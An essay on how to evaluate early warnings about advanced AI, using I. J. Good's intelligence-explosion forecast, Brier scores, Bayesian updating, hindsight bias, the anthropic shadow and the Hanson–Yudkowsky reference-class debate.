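# Early Warnings about Transformative Technology: Judging Foresight by Track Record and the Outside View

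## What an early warning claims, and two ways to assess it

An early warning is a claim that a technology will be dangerous, made when most experts do not yet take the danger seriously. People gave such warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) decades before anyone could build it. Some of them now look far-sighted and others look mistaken, but it is hard to judge who was right because a single warning usually contains several predictions, and some can be right while others are wrong.

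The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, gave an early warning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

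They did not, so Good can be judged to have made a confident forecast that failed. He can also be judged to have seen, sixty years ahead, a possibility that governments now have to deal with. In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for policymakers up to heads of government that the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote with others. Two days later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies had about an even chance of automating their whole research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In November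 he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

Official attention shows only that people take an idea seriously, and they can be mistaken. Some of the evidence behind that attention is more direct. GovAI cites a report from Anthropic that, in August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is relevant to the first step in Good's chain, machines helping to design machines, but it doesn't show whether an intelligence explosion would follow or whether the outcome would be bad.

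### Five claims in one warning

Both readings of Good are partly right, because each picks out a different part of what he wrote. A full warning about a technology contains five claims:

1. The technology is possible. Good granted that a machine of merely ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably have ultraintelligence for about double the cost.
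2. It will come by some date. Good's date was the end of the twentieth century; three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978.
3. It will come by some route. Good expected a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel. It would handle language well and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He also suggested that the artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters and receivers.
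4. It will do harm. Good put this mildly. The machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He allowed that the human race might become "redundant". Half in jest, he valued the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and noted that the sign of this sum was uncertain.
5. Acting early helps. Here Good's advice was the reverse of what later warners would give. His opening sentence makes human survival depend on the "early construction" of the machine.

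Sixty years later, Good's date has proved wrong, but the route he described was right in outline. Today's leading systems are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, work in language and learn partly by reinforcement, although their parts are not connected by radio. A machine that surpasses people at everything looks much more plausible than it did in 1965. The harm Good had in mind could not have occurred yet, because the machine he described does not exist.

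As for Good's advice, many of the people who take his intelligence explosion most seriously now want to slow it down. GovAI lists a speed limit on the growth of capabilities as one measure governments should develop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further by announcing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Veronica Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). Good probably had a different danger in mind. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), Jeff Kaufman interprets him as worrying that humanity would destroy itself without an ultraintelligent machine.

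Kaufman also remarks that he had only ever seen people cite the paper for one paragraph, which contains the definition, the explosion and the docile machine. The date and the radio transmitters appear elsewhere in the paper, so a reader who knows only that paragraph will overestimate Good as a forecaster.

Hits and misses are hard to count because the five claims can be checked at different times, and some may never be checkable. A date is the easiest to check, because once the year arrives, the forecast has either succeeded or failed. Building the machine would prove that it is possible, but no amount of waiting could refute that claim. Nick Bostrom made this point in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, arguing that the failure of some past predictions is not a good reason to conclude that AI will never arrive.

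In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh separate timelines, which give dates for milestones, from scenarios, which state that certain outcomes will follow if certain conditions hold. Most claims about the harm from advanced AI are scenarios, and nobody can score a scenario until its condition is met. The value of early action is even harder to check, because we would have to know what would have happened if nobody had acted.

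The claims we can check soonest, about dates and routes, therefore matter least to the warning itself. An excellent record of predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and when, does not test the claim that those systems will cause a catastrophe. Likewise, Good's missed deadline counts against his sense of timing but not against his worry about control.

The separate claims also multiply. Suppose a reader gives 80% to the technology being possible, 80% to its arriving by the stated date if it is possible, 80% to its doing harm if it arrives, and 80% to early action helping if the harm is real. The probability of the whole package is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A person can find every step likely and still think the complete warning more likely wrong than right. (The route drops out of this sum, because a technology can arrive by an unexpected route and do the same harm.)

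### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters can arrive at numbers like these in two broad ways. The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who published it with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and retold it at greater length in *Beware the 'inside view'* (2011).

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum and textbook to teach judgment and decision making in Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and recall how they had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about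 40% had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how their own team compared with the others, Fox rated it slightly below average.

The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years to finish. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

The first answers came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case at hand. The team extrapolated from how long the first chapters had taken and how many remained. They could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay them. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The past cases used for comparison are the reference class, here the other curriculum teams. The base rate of an outcome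 is the share of those cases in which it occurred, which for failure was 40%.

Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point that a forecaster then adjusts. To guess the height of a woman from New York, a forecaster should start with the average for women in the city, then raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. Fox's remark that Kahneman's team was slightly below average called for a similar adjustment, which made an already bad forecast slightly worse.

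Fox had known the relevant facts all along. His own first estimate was among the optimistic ones, and he connected the two only when Kahneman asked. Experiments have found the same thing on a smaller scale. In one that LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, on average, but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, on average.

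Good's forecast was an inside view, because he reasoned from what intelligence is, how many neurons a brain has and how fast electronic components might become. In the 1962 essay he recalled that when Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, most scientists had denied that such machines were feasible, out of what Good called "primitive scientific induction". Their reasoning looks like a crude outside view, in which no machine would ever think because none ever had. Over the next half century, the scientists' method was more accurate than Good's about the date, but it was a poor guide to whether machines would ever hold a conversation or prove a theorem.

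People disagree about which past cases to compare with a technology unlike any before it, because it lacks the many near-identical precedents that an essay deadline has. Some writers also use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely, for instance to contrast one's own reasoning with a view that takes account of what other people think, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes. Kahneman's narrower sense is the useful one here.

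### Scoring a probability

Good's "more probable than not" was a probability, though a vague one, and there are established methods, from weather forecasting, for checking probabilities against what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were overconfident but still informative, since rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher.

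Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance every morning has perfect calibration and is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier therefore proposed a score that also rewards telling the days apart. For events that either happen or do not, the Brier score in its common modern form is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on two days:

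- Monday, rain: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Tuesday, dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Her score is the average, 0.34. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, complete certainty of the wrong thing earns 1, and a person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.)

Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. Brier wanted this because earlier scoring schemes had tempted forecasters to adjust their forecasts to get better scores.

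The base rate also provides a benchmark for judging forecasts by their scores. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better, at about 0.10, and the difference measures what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate.

Good's score depends on what he meant by "more probable than not", which fits any probability above 50%. If he meant 51%, his date scores 0.26, barely worse than a 50% guess. If he meant 95%, it scores 0.90, close to the worst possible score.

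### Being right and being reasonable

A score compares a forecast with an outcome, but it cannot by itself show whether the forecaster deserved the result. It is easy to confuse being right, being right for good reasons, and having held a reasonable probability given what one could have known.

Fox's forecast of seven to ten years was right, but Kahneman calls its accuracy a fluke and says that it should not count as evidence for the outside view. An informal survey of one man's memory could not be expected to be so exact. The case for the method has to rest on the general point that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

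The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, is a harder example. It predicted significant advances from a single summer's work by a small group. Armstrong and colleagues judge this prediction wildly inaccurate, but conclude that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time because it came from the people who knew most about the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field with his criticism, turned out to be far closer to the truth. It was still sensible for a bystander to believe the Dartmouth group, and someone who sided with Dreyfus out of a dislike of computers deserves no credit for being right.

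Reasonable probabilities are the hardest of the three to judge, because a single outcome provides little evidence about them. Suppose that in 1965 one person gave ultraintelligence by 2000 a 20% chance and another gave it 5%. Since it did not arrive, both score well (0.04 and 0.0025, where lower is better), but the lower score does not show that 5% was the more reasonable estimate. Choosing between them would require either a long series of their other forecasts or a close look at their reasons. Likewise, if someone warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe and none occurs, that is little evidence against her estimate, because she thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

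We can still examine Good's reasons, and they are much better for some of his claims than for others. The step from "designing machines is an intellectual activity" to "a machine that surpasses us at every such activity could design better machines" holds up as well now as it did then, although how fast and how far the machines would improve is a separate question. He gave much less support for his date. He expected that people working closely with computers would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants, and he described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer".

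## What a fulfilled or failed warning shows about the person who gave it

Good wrote down his reasons, so a reader can judge them directly. Other people who gave warnings left little except the claim and what happened afterwards. How much a single success or failure reveals about such a person depends on how often people with no special insight would have had the same result.

### Updating on one success

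Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

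Suppose that 5% of the people who warn about new technologies have real insight, and that their warnings come true half the time, while other people's come true 10% of the time. Of 1,000 people who give warnings, 50 have insight and 25 of those are right, while 950 lack it and 95 of those are right. So 25 of the 120 people whose warnings come true have insight, and a fulfilled warning raises the probability that the person who gave it has insight from 5% to about 21%. The odds rise by a factor of 5, which is the likelihood ratio (50% divided by 10%).

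One success therefore quadruples the probability that the warner had insight, but the warner was still probably just lucky. A second success of the same kind would raise that probability to 57%, and a third to 87%. These figures assume that the successes are independent. Good's correct predictions about the route (a neural network that handles language and learns by reinforcement) may all come from a single idea, that the machine would resemble a human brain. If so, they count for little more than one success.

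The result depends as much on the 10% as on the 50%. If the event had been so likely that 40% of people without insight would have predicted it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25, and one success would raise the probability of insight from 5% to about 6%.

A correct prediction can even count as evidence against the forecaster's judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), derived this result from a model of forecasting and found data consistent with it in laboratory experiments and professional forecasts. For example, suppose a careful analyst seldom predicts market crashes and has a 10% chance of having predicted one that occurs, while a reckless analyst predicts a crash in 30% of all years, whatever the evidence. When a crash occurs, the reckless analyst is three times as likely to have predicted it.

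*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes professional forecasters' quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation, collected by the *Wall Street Journal*. It reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, and that those who had made one or two spectacular contrarian calls had the reputation of sages, although they were wrong more often than not. Nobody issues technology warnings every quarter, so a reader usually cannot look up the false alarms that would expose a reckless warner.

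### The warners nobody remembers

If 100 warners have no insight and each has an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, five will be right on average. The probability that all of them are wrong is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the probability that at least one is right is above 99%.

Afterwards, people remember the five who were right and forget the rest. An admirer can correctly point out that each of the five had only a 5% chance of being right by luck, and conclude that luck is an unlikely explanation. That argument would be fair if the admirer had picked the person before the event. If he picked the person because of the success, he needs to know how many others tried so that he can calculate the success rate.

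The 21% in the earlier example allows for this, because it counts the 95 lucky warners alongside the 25 insightful ones. But calculating it requires knowing that 5% of warners have insight, and we might not be able to learn that even from a complete list of warners. Among 100 warners, the earlier assumptions give 12 successes on average. If nobody had any insight and everyone was right 10% of the time, the average would be 10, and the actual count would often be three higher or lower by chance.

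Forecasting tournaments have the same problem even though they keep full records. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the statistician David Aldous simulated contests in which 300 people gave probabilities for 100 events. The contestants ranged from those who gave the true probabilities to those who were typically off by 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' answers varied more, and a few of them beat the best forecasters by luck.

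When no contestant was a near-perfect forecaster, the better ones won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make similar errors. He quotes a finding that the top performers in real tournaments stayed accurate for two more years, which luck would not explain.

Skill is easier to detect when comparing only two forecasters, but it still takes many questions. In *Who has the best probabilities*, Niall MacKay (2025) compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone who is always off by 10 percentage points. On evenly balanced questions, the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of getting the better score after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400. MacKay, a mathematician, won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 on the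 Brier score. A convincing margin would have been about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. Few people who warned early about a technology have left even twenty scorable forecasts.

### What a failure shows

The more confident someone was in a warning, the more it counts against her when it does not come true. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that her probability was correct and that there was never any danger. If she said 10% and nothing happened, that outcome had a 90% probability under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the reader's probability for the first hypothesis should fall from 50% to 47%. If she said 90%, the ratio is 0.1, and it should fall to 9%.

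About 22 independent failed warnings at 10% would count as much against a forecaster as one failed warning at 90%. Headlines tend to obscure this difference, because "expert warns of catastrophe" fits both forecasts equally well.

When the event does happen, it favours the warner over her critic, and by much more than a quiet outcome would have favoured him. Suppose she said 10% and he said 0.1%. The event is 100 times as probable on her view as on his, while a quiet outcome is only 1.11 times as probable on his view as on hers. Both thought the event unlikely, so neither predicted it in the ordinary sense, but her estimate was far less wrong than his.

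How heavily a score penalizes false alarms depends partly on its design. Suppose one forecaster always says 10% and a rival always says one in a million. Relative to the rival, the first forecaster loses 0.01 on the Brier score in each quiet period, when the event doesn't occur, and gains 0.19 if it does, so 19 quiet periods cancel the gain from one hit. MacKay describes an alternative for earthquakes and other rare events. The forecaster receives 1 − q in every period, where q is her stated probability, and if the event occurs she also receives the natural logarithm of q, which is negative. Higher scores are better, and she still does best by stating what she believes. With this score, it takes 114 quiet periods to cancel the first forecaster's gain from one hit.

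### How hindsight distorts the estimate

All these calculations need an estimate of how likely an event looked beforehand, and people who know the outcome are bad at making one. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in three experiments with Israeli students, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

In Fischhoff's first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description, while four others also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them received a false ending. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who read that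 the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the description, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People who read Good today are in a similar position and will naturally notice his neural network more than his radio transmitters.

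In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as if they did not know it. The effect shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not seen the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. In a related study from 1972, people gave probabilities for what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

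The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one success, which found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when all its comparisons were pooled. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis of 122 studies, also found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. The bias seems to be real, but its effect is probably usually smaller than a doubling of the odds.

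If the odds did double, someone who had given a disaster a 10% chance would later believe she had given it 18%. The person who warned of it would look less exceptional, and the people who ignored the warning would look more foolish than they were. According to Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), telling people about the bias does not help, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. Probabilities written down before the event are therefore much better evidence than anyone's later account of them.

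### Vague warnings and warnings that work

Some warnings are hard to score even when there is a written record, most often because they are vague. "AI will cause serious problems" is likely to come true whether or not the speaker understands anything about AI, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same is true when someone lists thirty things that might go wrong and later claims credit for the four that did.

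Even a forecast that gives an exact probability can be hard to prove wrong. Fischhoff asks who could refute a person who put the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%. The decade happened only once, and strictly speaking, the absence of such a war ruled out only an estimate of 100%.

A warning is also hard to judge when it prevents what it predicts. Suppose someone says there is a 90% chance of disaster unless people act. People believe her and act, and no disaster follows. If she was right and their efforts reduced the chance to 5%, that outcome had a 95% probability, compared with 100% if there was never any danger, so it is almost no evidence either way. If everyone had ignored her, the absence of disaster would have been strong evidence against her. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, which programmers spent years repairing. The outcome is consistent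 both with a real danger that the repairs averted and with there having been no danger.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the person who warned of it can always say that the warning prevented it, so readers should ask for evidence. Relevant evidence includes whether the warner said in advance what action would be enough, whether people took that action, what happened in places that did nothing, and whether the people making repairs found faults that would have caused the disaster. A warner who can't point to any such evidence can claim at most that the warning remains untested.

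### Extinction warnings

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit the person who gave it. Anyone who looks back at past predictions of the end of the world will therefore find that they all failed, however dangerous the world was.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this distorts estimates of risk. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe, say a huge volcanic eruption, occurs in some period, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives it. Among the histories in which people are still around afterwards, the share that contain an eruption is

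PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, survivors have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of finding an eruption in their past, which is 5.5 times lower than the true probability. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from the historical record about events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the part of history that no survivor can observe the "anthropic shadow".

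Their paper is mainly about natural hazards, and they note that ancient history generally holds little statistical information about man-made ones. The essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* still applies the idea to failed prophecies, and suggests that for all we know "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects the argument. He accepts that survivors on a dangerous planet will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the planet is not very dangerous, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

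A small example makes the cancellation visible. On one planet the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, and on another it is 1 in 11. On both, an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. An inhabitant who does not know which planet she is on looks back over eleven periods and finds one eruption, which her ancestors survived. The probability of that history is

- violent planet: 11 × 1/2 × (1/2)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0005
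- calm planet: 11 × 1/11 × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039

She should favour the calm planet by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it cancels out. The rate she observed, 1 in 11, is the one that best fits her evidence.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that she could not have observed anything else, because after a fatal eruption she would never have been born. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who studies the same record from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen the Earth's inhabitants die out, but has the same evidence about eruptions as they do, and Thomas sees no reason why they should reach different conclusions.

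The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If he survives the first round, he probably picked the safer gun, so he has reason to keep it for the second. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

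The debate is not fully settled. Thomas assumes that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and he expects some philosophers to dispute this. In the essay on roulette, the author accepts that the shadow would return if each of us were a random draw from all observers at the same point in their planets' histories, but finds that assumption arbitrary.

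Thomas has the stronger argument, and his conclusion also applies to warnings. Someone who gave extinction a 90% chance by last year made a bad forecast, even though only survivors can point this out. Our survival barely counts against someone who gave it 2%.

### When "early" becomes "wrong"

People whose warnings have not come true often say they were early, and sometimes this is reasonable. The essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. She advises against it because nobody knows whether the dose is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, and she then warns him against a higher dose. If this continues, the doctor will be wrong every time until the patient reaches a dangerous dose, and by then he will have stopped listening.

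Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and that otherwise the harm begins at one of ten equally likely doses, from 100 mg to 1,000 mg in steps of 100 mg. The first dose has a 5% chance of doing harm. After five safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless rises to 67%, so the patient is right to worry less about the drug in general. But the chance that the sixth dose will do harm is 6.7%, so the doctor's sixth warning is slightly better founded than the first. Warnings about successive AI models would follow the same pattern if the danger began at some unknown level of capability.

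The doctor can defend herself because she attached her warnings to doses and never said that any single dose would probably do harm. A warner who sets dates is harder to defend. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance of happening within ten years and repeats the forecast each decade until it happens in the fourth. Her Brier scores are 0.64 three times and then 0.04. Even with the final success, they average 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time.

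Some people keep postponing a predicted date without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance of occurring each year will, as long as it hasn't occurred, think it more likely than not to occur within the next fourteen years. But her first warning also implied a 40% chance that it would occur within ten years, 64% within twenty and 90% within forty-five. The longer the event doesn't occur, the more her forecast resembles a failed 90% prediction.

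This suggests a rule for warnings that have no date or whose date keeps moving. The evaluator works out the probability the warner gave, or implied, that the event would have happened by now. If it hasn't happened, the evaluator counts the warning as a failed forecast at that probability. When the warner issues a new version, the evaluator adds a new entry and keeps the old one. A warner who never offered a date or a probability, and will not supply one, has claimed only that the event is possible and should get no credit for timing if it occurs.

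By this rule Good has two failed entries, one for 1978 and one for the end of the century. If his "more probable than not" meant a 51% chance by 2000, and the chance was the same every year, he also implied about a 71% chance that the machine would exist by 2026. Its absence is then only mild evidence against him. If he meant 95%, the implied figure is over 99%, and calling his forecast "early" understates the error.

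## Choosing the cases to compare with

Whether 51% or 95% was a sensible probability for Good to give in 1965 depends partly on how often comparable inventions arrive on time, but it isn't obvious which inventions are comparable. We could compare his case with other ambitious engineering projects, with other confident predictions by distinguished scientists, or with other machines that nobody had come close to building, and we should not expect the same success rate in all three groups.

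Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing comparison cases the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that anything has indefinitely many properties, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man will live to 80. Among men his age, 60% reach 80, compared with 40% of those who smoke and 80% of those who run marathons. He does both, but the insurer has records of only three smokers who ran marathons, one of whom reached 80. People in a narrower class resemble the man more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only him.

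Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that offers real guidance about what to believe, although people usually treat it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears if all probabilities are conditional. The man's chance is 40% given that he smokes and 80% given that he runs, and these figures don't contradict each other. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which figure the insurer should use.

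*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can compare its forecasts for smokers and for runners with each group's death rate, and correct whichever are wrong. Someone forecasting the effects of advanced AI cannot make the same check, because they have only one case.

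### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "reference class tennis"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a well-known attempt to take the outside view of advanced AI in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He complained that almost everyone who wrote about the subject imagined in detail how it might happen and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in that kind of reasoning. He proposed looking instead at past occasions when growth suddenly became much faster.

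Hanson gave the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. During our ancestors' two million years of hunting and gathering, their population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson says a week to a month, which is shorter than his own factors imply. He thought that only an innovation that could replace or greatly improve human labour would have such an effect, and that machine intelligence was the most likely candidate.

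He estimated when this might happen by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each era. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so the next jump seemed overdue. When he instead used a more speculative era, the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, his estimate moved to about 2075.

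Hanson also inferred that the next jump in growth would bring only moderate inequality, and that an AI in somebody's basement would not take over the world. With each past jump, the first group to adopt the new way of growing seemed to gain a smaller advantage over everyone else. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

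Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, had already rejected this kind of argument on a mailing list. He argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005) that nobody could take an outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past cases were similar enough. Hanson had suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he chose this class. He added that no list of its members existed, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited his thesis. He asked why Hanson should not use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Kahneman's method had worked because the right class, other curriculum teams, was obvious.

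Hanson's defence was that a determined person can bias any analysis, which does not make this kind worse than the alternatives.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he called it "reference class tennis". A commenter on the forum LessWrong had dismissed the intelligence explosion by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson's class was past jumps in growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the point at which humans began to design things that evolution had not. In that class, people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that the class they chose was the right one.

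Yudkowsky's test was whether the new case resembles the past cases about as closely as they resemble each other. A student's next essay passes this test, so her past finishing times are a good guide to when she will finish it. The arrival of self-improving AI does not resemble the invention of farming that closely. In such cases he preferred to reason about causes and settle for vague predictions.

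In the comments, Hanson objected that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and said the important question was how reliable abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had proved when other people used them. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to cut off debate, but said the 2008 post had treated further argument as showing off. The two also debated at length how suddenly AI would advance.

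Yudkowsky is right that experiments on essays and Christmas shopping provide little support for extrapolating from two or three growth jumps. But a reader of *The Weak Inside View*, his essay proposing vague causal predictions instead, objected that a prediction nobody can refute is no better than unfalsifiable science. The reply was that someone who does not know the date should not pretend to. That position is honest, but a warner who takes it can't later claim credit for timing. Applied strictly, the barrel test would also rule out base rates for anything new, where people most need a check on a persuasive story.

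### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose Senate testimony came up earlier, has argued on both sides of this question. After reviewing research on forecasting tournaments in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), he recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he recommended that people stop using the term. Drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the things he had heard people describe as an outside view:

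- forecasting from a reference class
- extending a trend, such as the growth of world output
- averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias, for instance by moving a forecast later because people who think AI is important tend to expect it soon
- deferring to a large group, such as experts in a survey
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
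- starting from a low prior probability, even if it came from intuition
- a particular model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which other people called an inside view

The research that made the outside view respectable was mainly about reference classes, and Kokotajlo thought people were using its prestige to support other methods that went by the same name. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. When someone told him that an event was unlikely "on the outside view", the claim was sometimes based on a dataset and sometimes only on a feeling that the event was weird. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call it an analogy if they had only a few loosely similar cases.

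A critical review posted under the essay argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", which are still useful concepts. The reviewer had seen the slogan "taboo the outside view" make conversations worse, and thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. Another commenter saw a real difference between Kokotajlo's two lists, with the "outside" methods based on finding patterns and the "inside" methods on tracing mechanisms.

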